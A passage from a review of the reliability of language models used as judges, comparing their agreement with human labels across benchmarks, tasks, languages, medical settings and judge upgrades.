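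This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style and a judge can't succeed by favouring one model's writing. Tan and colleagues also expected the pairs to be hard to judge, because a model that solves a problem only sometimes will probably struggle to tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

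Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and scored a point if it chose the correct answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. That is poor, but not quite as poor as the researchers suggest when they describe it as no better than random guessing. A judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the correct answer in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A judge that couldn't tell which answer was correct would reach 50% only if it arbitrarily favored one answer in each pair and chose it in both orders.

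Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best general-purpose model, at 64.3%. Models that reason at length before they answer did better, with 75.4% for o1-preview and 80.9% for o3-mini at its highest setting.

All these models are now old. In 2026, Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same 350 pairs, and the judges' scores varied far more than on the chat answers of MT-Bench. The table gives Cohen's kappa for six of the judges.

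| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.271 | 0.392 |

The gap in kappa between the weakest and strongest judges was 0.604 on JudgeBench but only 0.135 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench GPT-5.4's kappa is about twice GPT-4o's. This is probably because MT-Bench's labels are human votes, and people often disagree about chat answers. No judge can consistently agree with voters who disagree with each other, which limits how much higher a better judge can score. JudgeBench doesn't have this limit because each pair of answers has one correct verdict.

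The 2024 and 2026 figures are compatible given their different scoring rules. GPT-4o mini matched the correct label on 67.6% of pairs in Norman and colleagues' main test, which showed each pair once, and it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when they swapped the answers. A judge that changes its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the main test would have counted about half of those pairs, or 19% of the total, as correct. GPT-4o mini was therefore right in both orders on roughly 67.6 − 19 = 49% of pairs, close to the 50% that Tan and colleagues reported for it.

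A kappa of 0.875 is high, but every wrong answer in JudgeBench is a mistake that GPT-4o made in 2024, and models have more trouble spotting their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore do much worse on answers from equally capable models, which are the answers a developer would now want to grade. JudgeBench has also been public since 2024, so its questions may be in newer judges' training data.

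### Whether a judge can grade what it cannot solve

To test whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, Tan and colleagues had four models solve JudgeBench's problems and also judge answers to them. Each model's success rates for solving and judging were close: 54.6% and 56.6% for GPT-4o, 64.6% and 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57.7% and 56.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, and 40.3% and 47.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is highly correlated with its ability to solve.

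The evidence for a correlation is weak because it comes from only four models. The comparison also covers only averages, so it doesn't show whether a judge fails on the same questions it can't solve. GPT-4o's solving rate was bound to be middling, since the researchers had removed every question that it always or never solved.

The coding results show that being able to write a working program was not enough to recognise one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% but judged only 26% correctly.

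In mathematics the pattern was reversed. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. This is no evidence that it could grade problems it couldn't solve, because each pair has only two answers to choose from. If Gemini had picked the right answer on the problems it could solve, and had held a firm but arbitrary preference on the rest, it would have scored about 69% (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.5).

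### What a correct reference answer changes

A judge that has the correct answer in its prompt only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how to measure uncertainty in language models, used this kind of judge to mark answers to factual questions. To check the judge, a person labeled 50 answers from each model for each of three question types. The judge and the person agreed on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of the answers for the three types.

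Nobody ran that judge without the reference answers, so the study can't show how much they contributed. The best direct comparison covered here is still the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when its prompt included a reference solution.

GPT-4 had written that solution itself, and the quality of a judge's own solution depends on how well the judge can solve the problem. GPT-4o gained much less on JudgeBench's harder questions, where a prompt that told it to write its own answer before analysing the two candidates raised its score from 50.9% to 56.6%. A reference from a trusted source does not depend on the judge's ability to solve the problem.

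Even with a correct reference answer, a judge needs to know how strict to be. For example, a chatbot may name only one of a question's three correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* prompted its judge to accept such an answer as long as everything in it was correct. Thakur and colleagues wanted graders to reject incomplete answers, but GPT-4 Turbo often accepted them even though it had the reference answers. The rubric has to specify whether incomplete answers are acceptable, and the user has to check that the judge follows it.

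### Close contests between systems

Developers mostly use judges to compare systems that are nearly equal, such as this week's and last week's versions of a chatbot. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that researchers usually validate judges on systems that differ much more. When they compared only systems of similar ability, every judge they tested had a "concerningly low" correlation with human judgments.

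A high overall correlation can hide this. Suppose people rank nine systems, which fall into strong, middling and weak groups of three. A judge puts every system in the right group but reverses the order within each group. Its rank correlation with people is 0.80, which most papers would report as a success. Yet when it compares two systems from the same group, it always prefers the worse one. The correlation is high because 27 of the 36 pairs come from different groups, and the judge gets all of those right.

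The same applies to agreement between judges. In *Magis-Bench*, four judges ranked 23 models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984 (1 means identical rankings). The models ranged from weak to strong, so the figure is little evidence that the judges agree on models close together in the ranking. It also doesn't show that the shared ranking is right. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges can agree because they share a preference for surface features, and that using the same rubric can inflate their agreement.

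Xu and colleagues also examined judges that compare every system with one fixed reference model, as Arena-Hard does. They found that these judges rank systems well only within a certain range of ability, even when the overall correlation is high. One possible reason is that strong systems beat a weak reference model on almost every prompt. If two systems win on 97% and 98% of prompts, the few remaining verdicts can't reliably show which is better.

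### Choosing among several answers to one prompt

In some products, a model drafts several answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the one the user sees, a method called best-of-n selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this method with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The dataset included its own quality score for each answer, which Landesberg used as the standard.

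GPT-5's scores correlated with the quality scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts draw poor answers from every model and GPT-5 gave those answers lower scores, but recognizing a difficult prompt doesn't help a judge choose among the answers to it. About 81% of the variance in the quality scores lay between prompts, and only 19% between answers to the same prompt.

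Landesberg measured the usefulness of the choice with a recovery rate:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

All three quantities are averages over many prompts. If one prompt's four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice is worth 0.74 on average and a perfect one 0.90. GPT-5's recovery rate of 21.0% would correspond to an average of about 0.78 on this prompt. GPT-5 found the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg reports the same pattern for five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

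One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. It gave the same score to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the software chose between them at random. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect.

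That second recovery figure slightly overstates the judge's ability, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer. GPT-5 also still had difficulty when the answers were close in quality, choosing correctly in 66.3% of pairs with a small gap, compared with 94.1% of those with a large gap. Pairwise comparison improved choices between two answers but did not always help in stricter tests with four.

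How much of the error was GPT-5's depends on the accuracy of the quality scores, which Landesberg did not check. If the scores contain random errors, no judge could reach 100%. Two of the four answers to each prompt also came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, so the differences between those two may often have been trivial. But the gap between 0.47 and 0.27 shows why a user who wants to pick the best draft needs to test the judge on answers to the same prompt.

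### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by deliberately making an answer worse and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. According to Dev and colleagues, a 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues found that judges often missed such changes, which affected an answer's facts, reasoning or adherence to instructions.

In the label-flip test from the study's own harness, GPT-4o mini rewrites an answer to reverse its correct label while keeping the topic and structure. On the two benchmarks of answers to dangerous requests, the four judges gave the new label an average of 50% of the time on FORTRESS, the same as random guessing, and 63% on HarmBench.

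On unchanged FORTRESS answers, however, these judges gave the expected label 83% of the time, so they were not guessing at random. If they had ignored the edits, they would have matched the reversed label only where they had missed the original one, about 17% of the time. They therefore seem to have reacted to some edits and missed many others.

Alternatively, some of the edits may have failed. GPT-4o mini might have avoided writing a truly harmful answer, and it also checked any edit for which Gemini 3 Pro returned a safety error. However, a human reviewer accepted all the edits. The samples are also tiny. With ten FORTRESS answers, the individual judges' scores of 30% to 70% represent three to seven correct labels.

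The harness applies the same idea to AI agents, using transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. One model plans edits to an agent's messages and another makes them, so that the transcript either violates or satisfies the rubric. There were 16 transcripts of each kind.

| Judge | Planted violations caught | Corrected transcripts accepted |
|---|---|---|
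| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.75% | 93.75% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 transcripts correctly, but five of Claude's six errors were missed violations, while four of Gemini's six were wrongly rejected corrected transcripts. Claude's errors would be more serious for a company that uses a judge to find dangerous behaviour, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it is 81% for both.

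Each test had only 16 transcripts, though, and Claude caught just three fewer violations than the other judges, a difference that chance could easily produce. People also had to rework 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations because the editing model's safety training interfered. The results are better evidence that a judge can be lopsided than that these particular judges are.

### Small changes of meaning

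*A Judge Should Know What Changed* sets two conditions for validity, stability under irrelevant edits and sensitivity to relevant ones, and measures both on the same judges. Its criterion is whether a scientific claim goes beyond the evidence.

In the claim "The drug may lower blood pressure in older adults", changing "older adults" to "adults" widens the scope, and changing "may lower" to "lowers" makes the claim stronger. If the evidence supports only the original claim, each edit makes it worse. Control edits change only the layout, word order or level of formality.

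One model generated the edits, a second from another family screened them, and three people then decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original, without knowing which was which. The study kept 246 of 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of 190 controls. It dropped every control edit that padded or elaborated a sentence, because the three people could not agree whether those edits altered the meaning.

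The seven judges gave graded scores, and the researchers used the same rule for every judge to decide when these counted as a changed verdict. They set the rule so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the control edits, which should not have changed it. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the control edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout worst at 9.3%.

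All seven judges noticed a wider scope more often than a stronger commitment, with averages of 38.3% and 26.2%. They were least likely to notice a missing hedge, such as "may", at 21.0%. (The abstract adds that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overstatement, but the paper itself lists that experiment as not yet done.)

The judges were all among their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so larger models might do better. The result also depends on the 90% rule, since judges would react to more edits of both kinds under a looser one. Still, these are the changes that matter when a judge checks whether a summary overstates a medical trial, and all seven judges would have scored well on a test of layout or order alone.

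The same study offers one explanation for why ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this weakness. The researchers trained a simple program to predict which of two answers was rated better in a benchmark, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. It correctly predicted 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% expected by chance. Always choosing the shorter answer matched 59.7% of the labels in RewardBench.

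A judge can therefore reach some of its agreement with the labels on these benchmarks without assessing quality. The labels may still be right, because a longer answer to a chat question may well be more complete. Judges also don't necessarily rely on the same features as the program, and the best ones agree with the labels far more often than it does, at about 85% on MT-Bench's clear votes and 96% on RewardBench.

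### Identical answers

A judge that sees the same answer twice should declare a tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference between exact copies "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in the dark. They combined a test for dark current with a test of whether the judge prefers the better of two different answers.

Their main study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, each with a preferred and a rejected answer of similar length. Two Qwen judges saw the preferred answer beside its exact copy, and also beside the rejected one. They worked with either a neutral prompt or a strict prompt that made them readier to declare a tie. Neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other. But their ability to pick the preferred answer varied with the prompt:

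| Judge | Preference between copies | Correct choice, neutral prompt | Correct choice, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 102 with either prompt | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 102 with either prompt | 87.3% | 79.4% |

The researchers had decided in advance that a judge was useful only if the lower confidence bound for its rate of correct choices was at least 75%. With the strict prompt, both judges fell short, Qwen3.6-35B by half a percentage point. For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt cut wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 but raised ties from 1 to 67. That could be an improvement if a wrong choice has serious consequences and a person can settle the ties, but not for a product that must pick one answer.

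A judge can also fail the check with identical answers and still choose well. In a repeat of the test with other models, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases with the neutral prompt. That was too many to show that its true rate was below the 5% limit, but it made the correct choice 89.2% of the time.

Recognizing a tie between identical answers is easy, because a judge only needs to notice that the texts match. In their ten-task study, Usami and colleagues also paired answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama 3.1 8B always named a winner, and Qwen2.5-14B did so 99% of the time, although both had called every pair of identical texts a tie. In 58 of 60 pairs, Llama chose the same position after the two answers were swapped, so its preference had almost nothing to do with the content.

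Usami and colleagues got much better results with short computer programs, where they could prove that two versions were equivalent by running both on every permitted input. They wrote 96 small problems, each with a correct program, a differently written program that did the same thing, and a faulty one. Three newer judges called every equivalent pair a tie. They also preferred the correct program to the faulty one nearly every time (96% for a Qwen3.8 model and 100% for gpt-oss-120b). All the problems came from eight simple templates, so the study shows that current judges can treat equivalent programs as equal and still prefer correct ones to faulty ones, but not that they do so on harder code.

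A judge that passes on average can also fail on one kind of question. In a larger test with 485 new items, a Qwen3.5 model never preferred one copy to another and chose correctly 80% of the time with the strict prompt. On the 77 items that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, it chose correctly 38% of the time.

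## Transfer to new tasks, fields, languages and judge models

Users rely on transfer when they measure a judge's accuracy on one set of answers and expect similar accuracy on another. The third premise is that agreement shown on one task holds on the next. The fifth premise, that better models remove the remaining errors, also depends on transfer. A developer who switches to a newer judge usually assumes that it is at least as accurate as the old one was in testing.

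A judge can be less accurate on a new dataset even if its accuracy on each kind of comparison stays the same. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the comparisons in the validation set are easy, its accuracy is 88% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60). If only 20% are easy in the new set, its accuracy falls to 67%. A user who knows both rates and the new mix can calculate the accuracy to expect, but not if the new set contains a kind of answer or a criterion that the validation set lacked.

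### From one task to another

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test of this kind covered here. Eleven models rated more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets with human ratings, on properties from grammar to the quality of recipes. The collection is called JUDGE-BENCH and is unrelated to the similarly named JudgeBench. Where the original instructions to the human raters were available, the researchers used them as the prompt, which avoids the mismatched definitions that Chehbouni and colleagues found in tests on SummEval.

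The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for labels and, for graded scores, Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. They also estimated how well one person's ratings matched the combined ratings where several people had rated each item. The table shows some results for two judges.

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
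| LLMBar, natural (following instructions) | kappa | 0.84 | 0.72 | not reported |
| LLMBar, adversarial | kappa | 0.58 | 0.20 | not reported |
| Inferential strategies (type of reasoning) | kappa | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Recipe generation | correlation | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Persona Chat (dialogue) | correlation | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | correlation | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
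| English–German translation, 2023 | correlation | 0.22 | 0.23 | not reported |

GPT-4o matched the human level on QAGS and exceeded it on recipes, but fell far short on dialogue and types of reasoning. Its kappas averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and ranged from 0.84 to −0.24, the lowest being on a set of conversations rated for safety. The average is therefore almost useless for predicting how the judge will do on a new dataset. Some of the low kappas may reflect lopsided labels, but the correlations, which don't have that problem, also vary widely.

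A judge's agreement with human ratings can differ on a newer dataset, even for the same task. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of translations fell from 0.63 on the 2020 data to 0.22 on the 2023 data for English–German, and from 0.54 to 0.17 for Chinese–English. One possible reason is that translation systems had improved and become more alike, which would make their output harder to rank. Changes in how people rated the translations could also have contributed.

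Two broader patterns in the study are less certain. On graded tasks, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features. But the comparison is across different datasets, so the tasks may explain the gap. On DICES-350, a safety dataset with both expert and non-expert labels, the models did not consistently agree more with either group. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. This would be a problem for LLM judges, which mostly grade machine-written text, but the tasks differed here too.

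All eleven models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges. The study is still useful because it tests the same judges on different tasks. Telling the models to reason step by step, adding examples and rewording the prompt did not systematically improve the results. Bavaresco and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human labels for each task before using it.

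### Changes in rank between benchmarks

A developer choosing a judge may care less about its exact accuracy than about whether it is the best available. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by kappa on three benchmarks. The order often changed between benchmarks, and eleven judges moved at least four places.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
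| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3rd | 13th | 12th |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5th | 20th | 17th |
| GPT-4o | 8th | 18th | 18th |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12th | 6th | 3rd |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17th | 5th | 10th |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near the top throughout. Llama 3.3 70B's rank changed most, falling 15 places, although the abstract gives a maximum of 14. The abstract's figure would be correct if it excluded Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked above Llama on JudgeBench but below it on MT-Bench. Excluding that model would also move Claude Opus 4.6 up to third on RewardBench, which would match the paper's claim that two judges were in the top three everywhere.

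Small differences in kappa can produce large changes in rank when scores are close together. On MT-Bench, Llama ranks fifth and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks fifteenth, but their kappas differ by only 0.030. The margin of error for each kappa is about that large, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain. On JudgeBench, where scores are much further apart, a 0.030 drop in kappa would move the fifth-place judge down only one place.

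Llama nevertheless did perform poorly on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.283, compared with 0.545 for the judge in 13th place. But the five lowest judges all scored between 0.271 and 0.325 on only 350 items, so whether Llama ranked 17th or 21st is largely due to chance.

Correlations between the published ranks are more useful than the largest single change in rank. The rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench, which both designate one answer in each pair as better, is 0.89, so good performance transferred well between them. MT-Bench's correlation with each of them is only about 0.50, which indicates poor transfer; its labels are individual votes, and the judges' scores on it are close together. The 0.89 is encouraging, but it comes from judges of widely different ability, and a developer choosing between two similar judges should expect their order to transfer less reliably.

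Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. This is a sensible way to shortlist judges, but it can't replace a test on the user's own task, because all three benchmarks are in English and none covers most specialist fields.

### Medical advice in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges in a setting far from the usual benchmarks. Rwandan community health workers had written questions like those they might ask when they need help with a patient, and five language models and local clinicians had answered them. The evaluation covered 524 questions and about 3,000 answers.

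Six doctors from a Rwandan district hospital worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as medical accuracy, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. If their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer with the third doctor, who acted as supervisor. The five LLM judges received the same rubric and four examples of human scores.

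Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent to the doctors |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |

Much of the disagreement was systematic. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. A user could partly correct for these tendencies, but only after comparing the judge with local doctors.

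Equivalence on this test is also a limited result, because it concerns expected scores rather than individual answers. If the doctors give two answers a 5 and a 3, and a judge gives them a 3 and a 5, the averages match even though the judge has reversed the order. Agreement on individual answers was low. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between an LLM and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two LLMs. The LLMs agreed with each other much more than with the doctors, so consensus among them would have been a poor substitute for checking against doctors' scores.

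The clearest failure was on demographic bias, which the rubric defined as bias based on factors such as age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. Virtually every LLM score on this criterion was perfect, but the doctors found bias in some answers. The doctors could have been wrong about particular answers, and the study has no independent standard to check them against. But a judge that gives almost every answer the top score can't help a user find the biased ones. An average over all eleven criteria would partly hide this problem.

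Four of the five judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content, and several rewarded length much more than the doctors did. With each standard deviation of added length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.57 for Claude, compared with 1.20 for both GPT-5 and the doctors. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, though they used a different measure and MT-Bench involves comparing answers rather than scoring them. Even so, a judge that passes a length test on chat answers may still need another on medical ones.

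The doctors' scores are an imperfect standard. Most of the doctors had three years of clinical experience, and their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for answers by other clinicians as for answers by LLMs. They may have favoured their peers, or the clinicians' answers may have suited local practice better. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could disagree with the doctors because it is closer to the truth. That explanation is more plausible for disputed treatments than for a criterion where the judge gives nearly every answer the same score.

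Some medical judges do better. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria examined for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

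The criteria probably explain part of the difference. In HealthBench, the judge only checks whether an answer meets specific requirements for that conversation, such as naming a drug and its dose. The surgical judge used the same classification scheme as the physicians. In Rwanda, the judges applied broad criteria on a five-point scale, without local clinical guidelines in the prompt. But the studies also differ in their models, patients and countries, so they can't show how much a better rubric would have helped in Rwanda. A judge that does well on surgical questions may still miss demographic bias in advice to health workers.

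### From English to other languages

The Rwandan study also compared languages. The gap between the judges' expected scores and the doctors' was larger in Kinyarwanda than in English by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but smaller by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. For Gemini it was larger by about 0.10, although the data are also compatible with no change. The Kinyarwanda set contained only 108 of the 524 questions, and these differed from the English ones, so some of the changes could come from the questions rather than the language.

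Fu and Liu (2025) avoided this problem in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* by using the same content in several languages. Their five datasets covered 25 languages in all and included tasks such as answering questions, solving maths problems and summarising. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for multilingual use, marked the datasets' own reference answers as correct or incorrect and, in a separate test, graded them from 1 to 5. A consistent judge would give an answer the same mark in every language.

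Fu and Liu measured consistency across languages with Fleiss's kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. In the abstract, they report an average of about 0.3 and conclude that LLMs are not yet reliable for multilingual evaluation. The values in the paper's main table average lower, at 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

These kappas exaggerate the inconsistency, however, because every answer is a reference answer and should count as correct. The labels are therefore very lopsided, as in the earlier example of 100 answers with only ten faulty ones. The formula for Fleiss's kappa can be reversed to estimate how often a judge's verdicts on the same answer matched across two languages:

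| Judge and task | Marked correct | Fleiss's kappa | Verdicts that match across two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | about 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | about 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths problems | 64.3% | 0.10 | about 59% |

GPT-4o's kappa on summaries is the highest in the study, but its verdicts there varied more between languages than GPT-3.5's did on reading questions. A low kappa alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Llama's result on maths is more worrying because its verdicts in different languages matched 59% of the time, when chance alone would produce 54%. Knowing its verdict on an answer in one language did little to help predict its verdict on the same answer in another.

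Fu and Liu tested judges only on correct answers because matching sets of wrong answers in many languages are hard to obtain. A judge that marks everything correct in every language would therefore be perfectly consistent and have perfect accuracy. The study can detect when judges reject correct answers, but it can't show whether they recognise wrong answers in Thai or Swahili as well as they do in English.

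Consistency with English was generally higher for European languages than for languages with little training data. On reading questions, kappas for Spanish and German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, while one judge's kappa for Telugu on maths problems was 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and Aya Expanse did not do noticeably better than the others despite its multilingual training.

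Fu and Liu found that asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32 with a general rubric, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with a detailed one. They tried this with no other judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a later multilingual study, varied both the judge and the prompt and reached the conclusion in its title. A prompt that makes one judge more consistent may therefore fail to help its replacement.

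Researchers often skip the checks that these results show are needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Another two checked only the judge's consistency, and eight included no direct check. Three of those eight used judges on languages with few digital resources, such as Nepali and Yorùbá.

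The figure of 23 makes practice look better than it is, because a check in one language counts even if the judge works in several. In one case, researchers built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. They assumed that the English result would carry over to the other four languages, where a test would have been most informative. The survey covers only papers in one large archive of language research, up to November 2025, so practice elsewhere may differ.

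It also describes a study of GPT-4 in nine languages, which found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed. The tendency was strongest in languages with fewer resources and in non-Latin scripts. A company that relied on such a judge could conclude that its chatbot works well in a language where it works badly. Neither validation in English nor a test of repeatability would reveal this error.

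### Replacing the judge

Developers also change the judge, often because a newer model is cheaper or the old one is no longer available. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons in March under the old judge and 66% in June under a new one. The chatbot may have improved, or the new judge may score its style higher. Regrading the March answers with the new judge would show whether the chatbot had improved by that judge's standard. Finding out whether the new judge is more accurate requires human labels or known answers.

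*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared different judges on the same answers. The judges included four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The other two judges, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, came from other companies.

Each of the two series contains three model upgrades. The researchers tested each of the six upgrades for significance on three datasets, making 18 tests, and used only the items on which exactly one of the two judges was right. After a correction for the number of tests, only two gains remained significant, both from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, the adversarial test of instruction-following, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%.

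Using a much larger model did not improve accuracy on every benchmark. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar and from 62.5% to 68.8% on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, it fell from 77.9% to 76.9%, well within the margin of error. The smaller model still had room to improve there, since even the best judge's kappa on PandaLM was 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people.

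No judge won on all four datasets in the study:

| Dataset | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | GLM-5.1 | 90.0% |
| PandaLM | MiniMax-M2.7 | 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | mimo-v2-pro | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical questions) | GLM-5.1 | 68.0% |

The study found no significant gains among the MiniMax releases, but this is much stronger evidence against large gains than against small ones. LLMBar has 419 items. If two judges differed in correctness on 42 of them, the newer judge would have to be right on about 28 and the older one on 14 for even an ordinary test to find a significant difference. That is a gain of 3.3 percentage points, and no MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

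More accurate judges also tended to be less biased. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding meaningless padding to an answer affected 54.7% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for MiniMax. Among the four MiniMax releases, the newest, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest rate of changed verdicts when the answers were swapped (14.7%). The differences between the releases are small enough to be due to chance, so this isn't good evidence that the newest one is worse, but it does show that an upgrade can leave a substantial bias in place.

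### What the frontier models add

The replacement study includes no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and newer versions of those companies' models have brought larger gains. Norman and colleagues' results allow comparisons of several pairs of older and newer judges. The first three columns of figures in the table are kappas.

| Upgrade | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
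|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 0.451 to 0.451 | 0.309 to 0.487 | 0.745 to 0.809 | 0.045 to 0.053 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 | 0.451 to 0.457 | 0.487 to 0.606 | 0.809 to 0.879 | 0.053 to 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 0.447 to 0.511 | 0.603 to 0.841 | 0.830 to 0.898 | 0.002 to 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6 | 0.440 to 0.484 | 0.633 to 0.782 | 0.886 to 0.871 | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4 mini | 0.432 to 0.376 | 0.466 to 0.372 | 0.795 to 0.798 | 0.050 to 0.013 |

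All four upgrades between larger models substantially improved scores on JudgeBench, whose hard questions have correct answers. This is the best evidence for the fifth premise. Two of the four upgrades barely changed the MT-Bench score, so a developer who tests only on MT-Bench could miss the improvement.

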